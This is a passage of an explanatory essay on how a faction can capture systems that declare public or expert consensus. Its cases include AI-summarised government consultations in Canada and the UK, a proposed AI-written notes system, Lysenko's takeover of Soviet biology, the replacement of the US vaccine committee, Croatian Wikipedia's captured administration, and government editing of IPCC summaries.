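# How AI systems that declare public consensus could be captured by one faction

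## What it means to capture a system that declares consensus

In February 2026 the Canadian government published a summary of a public consultation on artificial intelligence. The government had used four language models to identify common themes in the 64,600 responses. In *An Illusion of Consensus*, the law professor Michael Geist (2026) compared the summary with the 32 expert reports it also covered and found that the experts' disagreements over regulation were largely missing from it.

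The software and the officials who ran it were working as a consensus adjudicator, which is a system or body whose output people accept as a statement of what the public, or experts, agree on. Scientific academies and statistical offices have long done this work, and language models and rating algorithms now do a growing share of it. A faction is any group with a shared interest in the verdict, such as a party, a government, an industry, a platform owner or an organised set of users. It captures an adjudicator when it gains enough control to make the verdicts follow its own interest while they are still presented as consensus.

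### Five steps from opinions to a verdict

Turning people's opinions into a declared consensus requires decisions about whom to count, how to categorise what they said, how to combine it, who writes the result, and who may then use it as authority. Most of these decisions fall to the operator, the organisation that runs the system and can change its rules, models or data.

Choosing which responses to count can determine the result of a consultation. In October 2023 the UK's Department of Health and Social Care consulted the public on smoking and youth vaping, including plans to restrict disposable vapes, and received 118,756 responses. *Most responses to smoking bill consultation 'generated by AI bots'* (Bowthorpe, 2026) reports that the department classed more than three-quarters of them as the work of bots, nearly all opposed to the restrictions, and left them out of its analysis. Of the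 remaining responses, 79.6% supported the plans on disposable vapes, according to a University of Edinburgh study described in *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?* (Black, 2026). If every discarded response opposed the plans, support among all responses was a little under a fifth. The department that decided which responses came from bots had also proposed the restrictions. Nothing suggests that it classified them wrongly, but a less scrupulous operator would have had the same power to exclude responses.

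The consultation tool next sorts free-text responses into categories, called themes, and a worry without its own theme will not appear in any total. The Canadian ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), used several language models to sort its responses into themes and subthemes. Staff checked that at least 90% of responses landed in the right category, but BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation* reported that the ministry did not publish its prompts or explain how it judged success.

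The ministry also gave no numbers when it combined the themes into a summary of the country's views, so BetaKit, a Canadian technology news outlet, ran its own keyword count over the published responses. Words about economic benefits appeared in 35.6% of entries and words about harms in 34.6%. The ministry had listed AI adoption, with its gains in productivity, as the second major theme, but only 21% of entries mentioned productivity, while 27% mentioned environmental harm. Keyword counts are crude (a respondent can write "ethics" in praise or in complaint), so these figures do not prove the ministry's order wrong. But it is still unclear how the ministry arrived at that order, and a spokesperson for the minister did not comment on the weighting.

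Then someone writes up the result. The ministry wrote that respondents "strongly emphasized" the need for AI talent, and BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* noted that readers could not tell who held this view or how many did. Geist found that the summary similarly softened what the experts said. Many had argued that Canada does good research but fails to turn it into companies and products. The summary presented this as a set of parallel priorities with few trade-offs among them.

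The last stage is use. The Canadian government intends the consultation to shape its national AI strategy, and by that stage most people see only the verdict, not the responses or the choices behind it. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a working draft of March 2026, describe institutions with fewer stages, as a loop of input, processing and feedback, and warn that AI can weaken the links between the three. For an adjudicator, it is useful to split processing into categorising, combining and writing, because a faction may need to control only one of them.

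### Four meanings of consensus

People use "consensus" to mean at least four different things, which can lead to different answers. Suppose a town of 100 residents has to decide what to do with an old bridge. Sixty live on the north bank and forty on the south, and the two groups usually vote against each other. Each resident may approve as many options as they like, and ten engineers answer the same question.

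| Option | North bank (60) | South bank (40) | All residents (100) | Engineers (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the bridge | 58 | 12 | 70 | 4 |
| Repair it | 39 | 28 | 67 | 3 |
| Close it | 12 | 8 | 20 | 9 |

If consensus means the largest majority, the town wants to replace its bridge. If it means unanimity, there is no consensus. Diverse agreement, which is support from people who usually disagree, favours repair. 65% of the north bank and 70% of the south approve of repair, while only 30% of the south approves of replacement. Expert agreement favours closure. A mayor could announce any of these as "the consensus" and quote true figures to support it.

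Each meaning of consensus has a drawback. A majority rule lets the north bank win without any southern votes. Unanimity lets one resident block a verdict. Diverse agreement gives each bank a minority veto, meaning that either side can block a verdict by withholding its agreement. Requiring expert agreement narrows the question, probably to whether the bridge is safe, and somebody still has to decide who counts as an engineer.

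### What counts as capture

The idea of capture comes from the study of regulation. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. He didn't use the phrase "regulatory capture" in that paper, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. One of his examples was the weight limits American states had set for trucks by the early 1930s. Trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railways but could hardly compete over long distances. Stigler found tighter limits in states where the average rail haul was short, after allowing for the number of trucks on farms and the quality of the roads. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more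 and so competed with the trains.

He argues that small groups get their way because voting on every such question would take citizens far more effort than the question is worth to them. They leave it to representatives, whom an organised group with a lot at stake can then influence. Much the same holds for adjudicators, since very few Canadians will read 64,600 responses to check a summary.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss think scholars after Stigler diagnosed capture too easily. Almost any policy benefits somebody, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), they argue that showing a special interest had a motive or benefited is not enough. A claim of capture also requires three things: an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn, a shift in policy away from that interest and towards a special one, and intentional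 action by the special interest that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

The literature on capture often cites an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal body that supervised the railroads. Olney wrote that the Commission satisfied the popular demand for supervision, while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Carpenter and Moss object that the letter records the prediction of one observer with a stake in the matter and is no direct evidence of what the Commission did. The letter still describes a motive for capture, which is that a faction may gain more from steering a trusted body than from getting rid of it.

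Two of their refinements also apply to adjudicators. The first is that capture comes in degrees, and a regulator under some special influence may still leave the public better off than no regulator would. The second is that capture can be corrosive, meaning the industry gets weaker rules instead of favourable ones. An adjudicator captured in this way fails to announce an agreement that exists.

The two editors concede that requiring evidence of intent will miss some real cases. The problem is worse with a language model, because that evidence may be in prompts and internal messages that only the operator has, so a strict standard lets operators benefit from secrecy. It seems reasonable to keep the strict standard for accusations of capture, but to require much less evidence before calling a system easy to capture.

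The other difficulty is identifying the public interest. David Engstrom (2013) observes that claims of capture depend on the hard counterfactual question of what policy would have looked like had it served the public. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests using the statutes a legislature has passed as the baseline. An adjudicator has a closer baseline, which is the result of applying the rule of agreement the operator says it uses to what people actually think.

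### Why a verdict carries weight

Legitimacy is people's acceptance, or the justified claim, that a verdict deserves to be treated as binding or fair. Fritz Scharpf (2003), in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, starts from acceptance. When people share a belief that their government is legitimate, they feel obliged to comply with policies that go against their own interests, even when they could easily avoid the penalty. A faction that captures an adjudicator stands to gain this kind of compliance, because some opponents who would otherwise resist its demands will give way if they believe everyone else has agreed to them.

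Scharpf finds two sources of this belief in modern democracies. Input legitimacy comes from participation, with government responding to the preferences of the governed. Output legitimacy comes from policies that solve common problems. Vivien Schmidt, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, adds throughput legitimacy, which concerns how the procedure between the two runs, including whether it is open, accountable and competent. In her account, good results can make up for thin participation, and strong participation for poor results, but people will not accept bad policy just because the procedure was fair. A corrupt or biased procedure, however, damages trust no matter how many people took part or how well the policy works.

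Her argument is theoretical and concerns the European Union. It needs a qualification for adjudicators, because people can only lose trust over a bias they can see. The Canadian government called its exercise the "largest public consultation in the history of ISED", which is a claim about input. BetaKit's *Canada’s new AI strategy is off to a bad start* reports that more than 150 individuals and organisations had by then signed an open letter asking for more time, a differently composed task force and a rewritten survey. They could object to the deadline, the members and the questions because these were public, but they could not object to a prompt that the ministry had not released. People can therefore keep accepting a process after the justification for accepting it has gone, and a captured adjudicator depends on their doing so.

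### A working test

There is reason to suspect capture if changing only who controls the system, while the public's views stay the same, would move the verdict towards the interest of whoever is in control. Historians of regulation can only argue about what would have happened under different control, but with software, someone who has the responses, the model and the instructions can sometimes test it.

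The test helps to separate capture from four things that look like it.

Error is the simplest case. A tool with a 90% success rate on 64,600 responses would put about 6,460 in the wrong category. If those mistakes favour no particular side, whoever the minister is, the tool is inaccurate but nobody has captured it.

Unintended bias leans the same way no matter who is in charge. A language model that habitually balances every claim against its opposite would obscure experts' disagreements under a government of any party. The bias becomes capture if a faction notices it, benefits from it and blocks its correction, because the faction is then acting intentionally.

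Winning an argument changes the verdict by changing people's minds. The test holds people's opinions fixed, so it does not count persuasion as capture. If residents of the south bank come to support a new bridge, an honest operator of any allegiance will report that.

Honest reform is harder to judge, because a new rule can change the verdict while everyone's views stay the same, and the test alone cannot distinguish reform from capture by a faction. Telling them apart also requires evidence of whether the operator announced the rule before it knew which side would gain, whether its reasons would hold if the other side had gained, and whether it tells readers that the meaning of "consensus" has changed. A positive test result shows that who controls the system affects the verdict, but establishing capture also takes evidence of the intent and action that Carpenter and Moss require.

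Geist's comparison comes close to running this test. He gave the same 32 reports to ChatGPT and Perplexity, another AI service, asked for the major themes and areas of disagreement, and got summaries that differed notably from the government's. But he changed the models and instructions as well as the controller, and a model asked for disagreements will tend to find some. He also offers no evidence that anyone ordered the disagreements removed. A model's default behavior, civil servants' caution and a minister's wishes would each explain the result, so the Canadian case shows a declared consensus with less disagreement than its sources, but it does not prove capture.

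### Changing the criterion, then citing the verdict

A faction that cannot win under the existing rule of agreement can try to change the rule. Suppose the town has always required diverse agreement, and the north bank gains control of the council. The council switches to a simple majority, and replacing the bridge beats repairing it by 70 to 67. The council then calls the new bridge the town's consensus, so southerners who object to the rule appear to be resisting the public.

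The council can even put the new rule to a vote. If all sixty northerners approve of majority rule and all forty southerners reject it, the rule passes with 60% if a majority is enough, but fails under the old criterion because no one on the south bank supports it. The vote is supposed to justify the new criterion, but its result depends on which criterion is used to count the votes. Scharpf argues that in democracies, not every group of people forms a political community in which a majority may legitimately bind the rest, and a majority vote can hardly settle whether a particular group does.

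A less visible method keeps the rule's name but changes the groups. Suppose the council still requires diverse agreement but divides the residents into 50 drivers and 50 non-drivers, and the 70 people who want a new bridge are split evenly between the two groups. Replacement then has 70% support in each group, while repair can have at most 66% in the group where it is weaker. The verdict flips to replacement, although no resident has changed their mind and the council can truthfully say that it still requires agreement across groups.

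### The systems in use and a proposal to extend them

Several kinds of adjudicator already run on software. Consultation tools such as the British government's Consult sort free-text answers into themes. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026) lists Go Vocal, Pol.is, Remesh, Cortico and Dembrane among the products that help organisers identify consensus. Other models, such as Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, write consensus statements, which are meant to express what a group can jointly accept. Community Notes, on the social network X, attaches a correction to a post when raters who usually disagree with each other find the correction helpful. Chatbots and AI-written encyclopedias tell users what most people or most experts think.

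*Design Sketches* (December 2025), from the research group Forethought, includes a proposal called "Community notes for everything", which would extend the Community Notes idea to the whole web. A reader who comes across a doubtful claim on any site would see a small card with context that a large consensus of readers will find helpful. AI systems would write the notes, and AI classifiers would predict whether readers would approve of them, so a note could appear before anyone had rated it. Readers' real reactions would serve as a later check.

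Forethought expects adoption and trust to be bigger obstacles than money. It guesses that each tweet would take 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models produce and providers charge for), or roughly $0.01 to $0.10 with high-quality models at 2025 prices. That might be too expensive to pay for each reader separately, but at the upper figure a tweet with 10,000 readers would cost a thousandth of a cent per reader. Forethought also acknowledges that AI could make matters much worse, and leaves those risks to a later article.

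One such risk comes from the design. On X, people rate a note before it appears to everyone. In the proposal, a classifier's forecast of agreement initially replaces those ratings, and whoever trains the classifier decides what the forecast rewards. Readers' reactions would correct the forecast only for notes they see. A note that the classifier wrongly held back would get no ratings, and its absence would look the same as a lack of agreement, unless the operator also showed readers a sample of rejected notes.

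## Knowledge bodies whose members were replaced by one faction

A faction that can appoint and dismiss an expert body's members can change its verdicts without changing its rules. Outsiders may keep trusting the body because its name and votes look the same as before. Stalin's government did this to Soviet biology by force, and a small group of volunteers did it to the Croatian edition of Wikipedia using fake accounts. Each side in the dispute over the American vaccine committee accuses the other of capturing it.

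### The Lenin Academy of Agricultural Sciences

Soviet genetics had an international reputation in the 1920s. Its best-known figure, Nikolai Vavilov, collected seeds in about 50 countries over his career, and in 1929 he became president of the Lenin All-Union Academy of Agricultural Sciences.

The agronomist Trofim Lysenko offered the government quicker results than the geneticists did. He chilled the seeds of winter crops so that farmers could sow them in spring, promised much larger harvests, and believed that plants would pass on the changes the cold had made. *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) recounts how officials ordered farms to adopt the method in 1931, although leading breeders had advised thorough tests first. By 1935 the method had proved very laborious, and it could harm germination. Lysenko blamed enemies for the problems, an explanation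 that appealed to Stalin.

Vavilov lost the academy's presidency in 1935. In April 1937 Lysenko complained to its governing board that the academy's leaders gave his work too little support, and soon afterwards the authorities shot the new president and two deputies. Between 1936 and 1938 they shot 12 of the academy's 52 full members on false charges. Lysenko became president in 1938. The next year he and his ally Isai Prezent denounced Vavilov to the prime minister, and the police arrested Vavilov in 1940. He died of starvation in prison in early 1943.

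Even after this, biologists went on teaching genetics and criticising Lysenko. At two conferences at Moscow State University, in November 1947 and February 1948, leading figures from several branches of biology attacked his views. Lysenko had already written to Stalin on 27 October 1947 to ask for administrative measures against the geneticists in both research and teaching. Stalin replied four days later that the only scientific theory in biology was that of Ivan Michurin, a dead plant breeder whose name Lysenko had attached to his own doctrine.

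In the summer of 1948 the government appointed 35 new full members to the academy by decree, without an election. The academy then met in Moscow from 31 July to 7 August, before an audience of about 700. Lysenko's address, which Stalin had reviewed, took up the first day. Eight of the 56 speakers defended genetics. Nearly all the others, including 15 of the new members, praised Lysenko. In his closing statement, Lysenko announced that the Central Committee of the Communist Party had examined and approved his address. Three of the eight who had defended genetics recanted at once, and others did later. Only the geneticist Joseph Rapoport refused, and the party expelled him.

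Without the 15 newly appointed speakers, the defenders of genetics would still have been only eight out of 41, so the new appointments do not by themselves explain the majority. The terror had killed or silenced many who would have joined them, and organizers prepared the meeting on Stalin's instructions. Some speakers also said things they did not believe. Pavel Luk'ianenko had used genetic methods to breed a high-yielding wheat that resisted rust, a fungal disease, but he told the meeting that he owed it to Michurin's biology. Because the count of speeches depended on who was in the room and what they dared to say, it could not show what Soviet biologists thought.

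Lysenko's side justified all this as the liberation of biology from a hostile clique. He had told Stalin that genetics in capitalist countries served eugenics and racism and was of no use to farmers. At the meeting, speaker after speaker complained that geneticists had oppressed them and had kept Michurin's ideas out of the universities. Vasilii Nemchinov, who ran the country's main agricultural college, denied that the college had driven out Lysenko's followers, and he soon lost his job to one of Lysenko's supporters.

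The dismissals began within days. On 23 August the minister for higher education ordered universities to get rid of everyone who had "actively fought against Michurinists". Vladimir Strunnikov, the academician who headed a later Soviet historical commission, wrote that 127 teachers, including 66 professors, lost their posts that autumn alone. He put the total dismissed, demoted or removed from leadership at several thousand. Officials also withdrew and destroyed textbooks, and destroyed strains of mutant organisms that researchers had built up for their experiments.

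Some scientists protected colleagues by giving way in public. Vavilov's brother Sergei, a physicist and president of the separate USSR Academy of Sciences, declared Lysenko right and promised to eliminate "reactionary-idealistic biology", but wrote in his diary that everything was "so sad and shameful". In return for his public support, the party let him carry out the purge inside his own academy, which lost fewer people than the universities did.

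Effective opposition came from a field that the state needed. Party officials had planned a similar meeting to condemn quantum physics and relativity, and dropped it only because nuclear research mattered to the military. In 1955, two years after Stalin's death, more than 300 scientists, including heads of the nuclear and space programmes, signed a letter demanding an end to Lysenko's dominance. Lysenko lost the presidency of the agricultural academy but remained an adviser to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Over the next two years, geneticists set up laboratories inside physics institutes. Genetics returned fully to education only after Khrushchev's fall in October 1964.

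The agricultural academy was the last to recover, and Soviet genetics recovered outside it. Pavel Lobanov, who had chaired the 1948 meeting, was the academy's president from 1965 to 1978, and Lysenko's followers continued to run departments and train students. The 35 appointments probably helped Lysenko's side more in those years than at the meeting, because members can keep choosing new members after their patron has gone.

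### The American vaccine committee since June 2025

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) is a panel of outside experts that recommends vaccine policy to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., removed all 17 of the committee's members and chose new ones.

Kennedy, who had long campaigned against vaccines, said he was replacing all the committee's members to restore public trust. He argued that conflicts of interest had compromised them and that the committee had become a rubber stamp for any vaccine. In effect, he was alleging that industry had captured the committee.

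The new committee soon downgraded the recommendations for COVID-19 shots and for giving newborns the hepatitis B vaccine. On 5 January 2026 the CDC also cut the number of vaccines it routinely recommends for children, using Denmark's shorter schedule as the model. Techdirt, a technology and law blog that is fiercely critical of Kennedy, observed that nothing indicated the new committee had asked for this cut. The department apparently made it without waiting for the committee's advice.

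The American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional society for children's doctors, published a separate vaccination schedule, and groups of states on the West Coast and in the Northeast began making joint recommendations. Parents could now find two or more official-looking accounts of what experts agree on. This limits what a faction gains from capture, but the public also loses a single trusted source, and most parents have no good way to tell which list to trust.

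The pediatricians and other medical groups also sued, arguing that the changes to the committee and the schedule broke the law on how federal agencies must make decisions (Techdirt, *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS*, 2026). On 16 March 2026, Judge Brian Murphy in Boston largely agreed. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports that Murphy found a breach of the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires such panels to be balanced, and called Kennedy's choices "distinctly unqualified". He barred 13 appointees from serving, set aside the new committee's votes and blocked the January cut to the childhood schedule.

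The ruling drew a political response as well as a legal one. The law professor Jonathan Turley (2026) attacked the judge's record in *Murphy’s Law*, recalling that the Supreme Court had twice rebuked Murphy over earlier orders against the administration's immigration policies. Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule* reports that President Trump later signed an executive order that recommended fewer vaccines for most children and urged parents and doctors to space out the rest. A president can issue such an order without a committee.

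The administration appealed only against the ban on the 13 appointees, not against the loss of the votes or of the new schedule. At a hearing on 6 October 2026 its lawyer, Matthew Zorn, told the appeals court that Kennedy could not rebuild the committee while any new appointment might also be blocked. The judges had doubts about Murphy's order too. David Barron, the chief judge, said it contained no explanation of why the law authorised or justified blocking the appointees.

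By then the committee had not met since the March ruling. It had cancelled two meetings and seemed likely to cancel a third, and the administration said the committee lacked the quorum to issue recommendations on flu shots and other vaccines. The medical groups replied that the health department had itself stalled the appeal for months, according to Law360's *Med Groups Slam HHS 'Red Herring' Bid To Fast-Track Appeal*. Whoever caused the delay, restoring a working committee was much harder for the court than cancelling the votes.

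### Testing both accusations by one standard

Kennedy says vaccine makers captured the old committee, and his opponents say he captured the new one. Under Carpenter and Moss's standard, each side must show not only motive but also a shift away from the public interest and deliberate action that caused it. A reasonable baseline for measuring that shift is the advice that qualified people with no stake in the outcome would give on the same evidence.

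Kennedy's claim rests mostly on motive. A member who takes money from a vaccine maker has a reason to favour its products, and it is fair to want such people off the committee, but this does not show that a vote changed. A long run of approvals does not show it either, because the committee normally considers vaccines that the Food and Drug Administration has already licensed, so even an honest panel would approve most of them. Better evidence would be a recommendation that passed on the votes of members with industry ties, although panels without such ties had rejected it on the same data.

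Denmark's schedule is weak evidence of this sort, even though a competent health service there recommends fewer vaccines. Techdirt cites a Danish official who pointed out that Denmark has free healthcare for everyone, fewer serious outcomes from the diseases it leaves off its schedule, and a population that largely trusts its institutions. Two honest panels could therefore read the same studies and give different advice in the two countries.

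The claim against Kennedy is much stronger on intention and cause. He dismissed every member and picked their successors, and the committee's advice then moved towards views he had held for years. The law lets a health secretary choose members, but Judge Murphy found that these choices broke the requirement of balance. The claim is weaker on the public interest. The judge's findings concerned the committee's balance and its members' qualifications, and a court is poorly placed to decide whether newborns need a hepatitis B shot. On that question Kennedy's critics rely on the medical societies, which his supporters can say are also partial.

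This exchange could go on forever, since each side can accuse the next referee. The way Kennedy carried out the change is easier to judge. If his real complaint was conflicts of interest, he could have published a rule on which ties disqualify a member and applied it to each of the 17 members and to the newcomers. The rule would also have had to cover people with a stake in lawsuits or campaigns against vaccines. Kennedy instead removed all 17 together, which makes much more sense as a way to get a different majority than as a way to exclude the members with conflicts.

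On this evidence, the case that the replacement committee was captured is much stronger than the case against the original one. Both claims could still be partly true, because capture comes in degrees. If industry did have some influence over the old members, that would be a good reason for stricter conflict-of-interest rules, but it would not justify letting one side of the dispute choose the whole panel.

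### Croatian Wikipedia

Anyone may edit Wikipedia, and the volunteers of each language edition write their own rules and choose their own leaders. The Wikimedia Foundation, the American charity that hosts the encyclopedia, rarely interferes. A report the Foundation published in June 2021 concluded that a small group had de facto control of the Croatian edition from 2011 to 2020. The report described the group's members as apparently "real-life friends, ideological sympathisers, and political allies", according to passages quoted in The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas*.

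The faction took control by holding a few technical posts. An administrator can block other users, a "bureaucrat" can add or remove administrators, and a "checkuser" can see the internet addresses behind accounts to check whether one person is running several. For *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, Kharazian, Starbird and Hill (2023) interviewed 15 people from the Croatian and Serbian editions of Wikipedia and the wider movement about the takeover. The founders of the Croatian edition gradually left between 2005 and 2007, and a second generation took over. For a time, one of its leaders was practically the only active bureaucrat. Another installed friendly administrators and two checkusers, one of whom later fabricated data to clear himself.

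The group then rigged elections for administrators with sockpuppets, which are extra accounts that one person runs while posing as several people. The Signpost (2024), Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, quotes a summary by University of Washington researchers saying the fake accounts were meant "to give the appearance of grassroots support". The group also controlled the checkusers, whose job was to detect false voters. Members settled their position in private chats on Discord and Telegram, then presented it on the site as the community's view.

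Readers got a distorted history as a result. The fascist Ustaša regime, which ruled Croatia during the Second World War, ran the Jasenovac camp. The English, German, French and Spanish editions of Wikipedia called it a concentration and extermination camp, but between 2017 and 2020 the Croatian article described it as a "collection and labor camp". The article also gave the much lower death tolls claimed by known Holocaust deniers the same weight as the work of professional historians. Another Croatian article claimed that Hitler had invaded Poland because Poles had committed genocide against Germans.

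The administrators defended their conduct as ordinary enforcement of the rules. One cited the policy against hate speech when blocking an editor who had pointed out the site's far-right bias. Others repeatedly deleted a contributor's edits on gay and transgender subjects over points of language or style. The edition had very few written limits on administrators' powers. Even in June 2021, the Croatian page on administrators did not explain how to remove one, and the edition had never adopted a policy on when they could block people.

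Editors began complaining about Croatian Wikipedia in about 2007. In 2013 a Facebook page began to publish its worst articles, Croatian newspapers covered the story, and the education minister told students to use other sources. Several editors tried and failed to regain control from inside. In principle they could appeal to volunteers across all Wikimedia projects through a public discussion called a request for comment. Smallbones (2021), in *Croatian Wikipedia*, quotes the Wikimedia Foundation's report on the "evident failure" of that route to fix the problem over the years.

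In November 2020, an administrator known as Kubura was banned from every Wikimedia project for using sockpuppets and other abuses. Accounts differ on who deserves the credit. The Record names the Foundation, but Smallbones describes a community vote in a request for comment, and Kharazian and colleagues also mostly credit volunteers. The dates support the volunteers' role, because the expert who wrote the Foundation's report started work only in February 2021. The Foundation's head of trust and safety admitted that it had not adequately understood some of the risks. On either account, the decisive step was a ban from outside the Croatian edition, which the group could not overturn with the positions and false votes it had there.

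The Serbian edition seems largely to have escaped capture, though about as many people read it and nationalists had the same reasons to want control of it. One of its founders recalled giving administrator rights to anyone who stayed and edited for a month, and bureaucrat rights after two. Later rules let the community remove administrators and required voters to have had an active account for at least three months and to have edited recently, which made sockpuppets harder to use. Its editors were also politically divided, and one put the split between liberals and right-wingers at 50-50.

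These findings are only suggestive. Only five of the interviewees came from the Croatian edition, and part of the account of its early leadership comes from the Serbian founder. Serbian also has more speakers, so its edition had more potential editors. And according to The Record, the Foundation's report pointed to possible far-right editing in the Serbian edition too. Still, letting in many strangers early seems to have helped the Serbian edition, though it sounds risky. By the time a faction wanted control, too many unconnected people held the edition's offices for the faction to take over.

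Croatian editors have since elected new administrators and written some basic rules. The Foundation's report warned that the banned users might return under new names, and recommended that the Croatian edition choose its administrators jointly with its sister editions or merge with them.

### The accusation as a tool

In all these cases the old procedures continued. The academy heard speeches for and against, the vaccine committee voted, and Croatian Wikipedia held elections. A faction has good reason to keep the procedures, because they persuade people who do not follow the membership. Rule changes also tend to attract more attention than new members, who may go almost unnoticed, especially if they are known only by usernames.

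The American changes happened in public, and doctors could publish a rival list and sue the government. A court set aside the new committee's votes less than a year after Kennedy replaced its members. The Croatian group, whose members went by usernames, lasted about nine years. Lysenko's doctrine stayed in force for 16 years after the 1948 meeting, under governments that punished dissent. These three cases differ too much to isolate a cause, but captures seem to last longer when outsiders cannot see them or cannot safely object.

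Lysenko and Kennedy both began by accusing the people they wanted to replace. Accusing a body of capture helps a faction because it discredits every member, including those with no conflicts of interest, and lets the faction present a purge as a repair. It also weakens the members' defence, since anyone who protests can seem to be protecting a privilege, and Nemchinov lost his job despite his denial.

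But the same accusation was true in Croatia, where the volunteers who made it were also trying to remove the people in charge. Unlike Lysenko, they brought evidence about particular accounts to a forum they did not control, and Croatian editors then elected the replacements. An accuser who wants an honest panel can accept such terms or let a lottery among qualified candidates choose its members, but one who insists on choosing them personally is asking for the same power that the old members supposedly abused.

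## Governments that controlled the consensus text or the official figures

When a government replaces the members of an expert body, critics can compare the old and new names. A government can get a similar result with fewer dismissals by controlling the short text or single number published under the experts' authority, since few people look any further. Governments have negotiated official summaries of climate science in this way since 1990, under public rules. Argentina's government understated inflation for years while the national statistics office kept publishing under the same name.

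### Line-by-line approval at the IPCC

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body founded in 1988, recruits scientists to assess published research and does none of its own. Its three working groups cover the physical science, the impacts of warming, and mitigation (ways to limit emissions). Each group's full report can exceed a thousand pages and comes with a Summary for Policymakers of a few dozen pages. Ministers, journalists and treaty negotiators mostly use the summary.

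Governments approve the summary of an IPCC report, and the IPCC's procedures (2013) define "approval" as "detailed, line by line discussion and agreement". They give the full report only "acceptance", which means they agree that it is comprehensive, objective and balanced but do not negotiate its wording. The full report's cover has to say that governments have not approved it in detail.

The scientists draft the summary alongside the full report, and governments comment in writing before the final session, which lasts about a week. In that session, staff project the text on a screen, delegates object or propose changes, and the scientists say whether each change fits the underlying chapters. Hughes (2024), in *The Politics of Approval*, says the chairs move the hardest passages out of the main hall into small "contact groups". Delegates work by consensus, so one determined government can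 hold up a sentence, which is the strongest form of minority veto. If delegates can't agree, the IPCC's principles also allow them to explain the differing views and record them on request.

The summary must also be consistent with the full report. This rule makes it hard for a government to insert a false statement, but leaving a sentence out doesn't break it. Political pressure therefore tends to produce vague wording and omissions, the kind of influence that Carpenter and Moss call corrosive.

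Some governments use this power more than others. Hughes attributes 59% of the interventions recorded in the three sessions that approved the IPCC working groups' latest summaries, in 2021 and 2022, to the European Union and its members, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States. Most countries that ever attended the sessions on the IPCC's overall synthesis reports sent one delegate on average, and one delegate cannot sit in two contact groups at once.

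Governments also influence the draft before the session. *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports* (Crippa and Bayer, 2026) examines government comments on the draft of the 2022 mitigation summary. The scientists changed the text in response to 31% of the comments and deleted something in response to 8%. Many of these changes were improvements. For example, the United States asked why solar power supplied less electricity than wind when their capacities were about equal, and the scientists added the explanation.

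More worryingly, a government's comments succeeded more often when the scientists responsible for the passage worked in its country. Crippa and Bayer attribute this to career incentives, since scientists employed directly by governments showed no such favouritism. But when they randomly varied the nationality attached to a comment in an experiment, nationality had no effect on scientists' decisions. They argue that the experiment left out features of the real process. Another possible explanation for the pattern is that scientists and officials in the same country read the same research and notice the same faults.

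### The figures deleted in Berlin

In April 2014, representatives of 107 governments met in Berlin to approve the mitigation summary. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers environmental talks, described the meeting in its *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014). The draft sorted countries into the World Bank's four income groups and showed each group's emissions. The scientists had chosen income because it determined a country's emissions more than any other indicator they had assessed.

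Several developing countries objected, and their objections had some merit. The draft grouped countries by their income at one point in time, so a country that had grown quickly was placed in a higher group along with its rising emissions, which can distort the trend. Income also leaves out history, including which countries had emitted the most in the past. And governments were about to negotiate a new climate treaty, where such a table could affect who had to cut emissions.

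The argument lasted three days. The scientists offered to keep roughly the same groups but confine the word "income" to a footnote, and some governments refused that too. A co-chair then asked the contact group to delete four figures, three based on income and one on regions, and the group also cut the related text. One country proposed telling readers which chapters of the full report contained the deleted material. China, India, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Egypt were among those that opposed this, and delegates removed two existing references to those chapters from the draft.

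Governments' objections did not always succeed. The draft attributed 80% of the growth in emissions between 2000 and 2010 to burning fossil fuels, and Saudi Arabia wanted to drop the words "fossil fuels" and cover a longer period. Other governments defended the sentence, and the IPCC's chair warned that removing it would make headlines. The final text attributed about 78% of the growth from 1970 to 2010 to fossil fuels and industrial processes, and said the share was similar for the last decade of that period.

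The section on international cooperation fared worse. Stavins, a Harvard economist and the section's lead author, published his letter of complaint to the co-chairs in *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (2014). A contact group began work at about 11 pm on the last Friday and removed almost 75% of his text within a few hours. Several of the group's members were their countries' negotiators in the treaty talks, so they were approving an assessment of their own work. Stavins blamed the procedure rather than any particular country, because nearly all the delegates rejected whatever did not suit their negotiating position. He stressed that the full report was unchanged.

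In their reply, the IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2 (International Cooperation)* (2014), the co-chairs admitted the deletions, pointed out that the scientists had agreed to the final text, and called the summary "the current consensus between governments". That description is accurate, but a reader who takes the summary for the consensus of scientists won't suspect that governments may have objected to what it leaves out.

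### Does approval bind governments?

*Data Deleted From UN Climate Report Highlight Controversies* (Howard, 2014) covers three responses by IPCC authors that the journal *Science* published in July 2014. David Victor and two colleagues defended grouping countries by income but regretted the loss of country data, which also helps to show how trade affects emissions. Victor told Howard that governments with the power to approve a summary will use that power to keep out whatever is inconvenient. He saw no way to fix this, and he doubted that earlier talks would help, because almost none of the 38,000 comments on the drafts gave any sign of the dispute.

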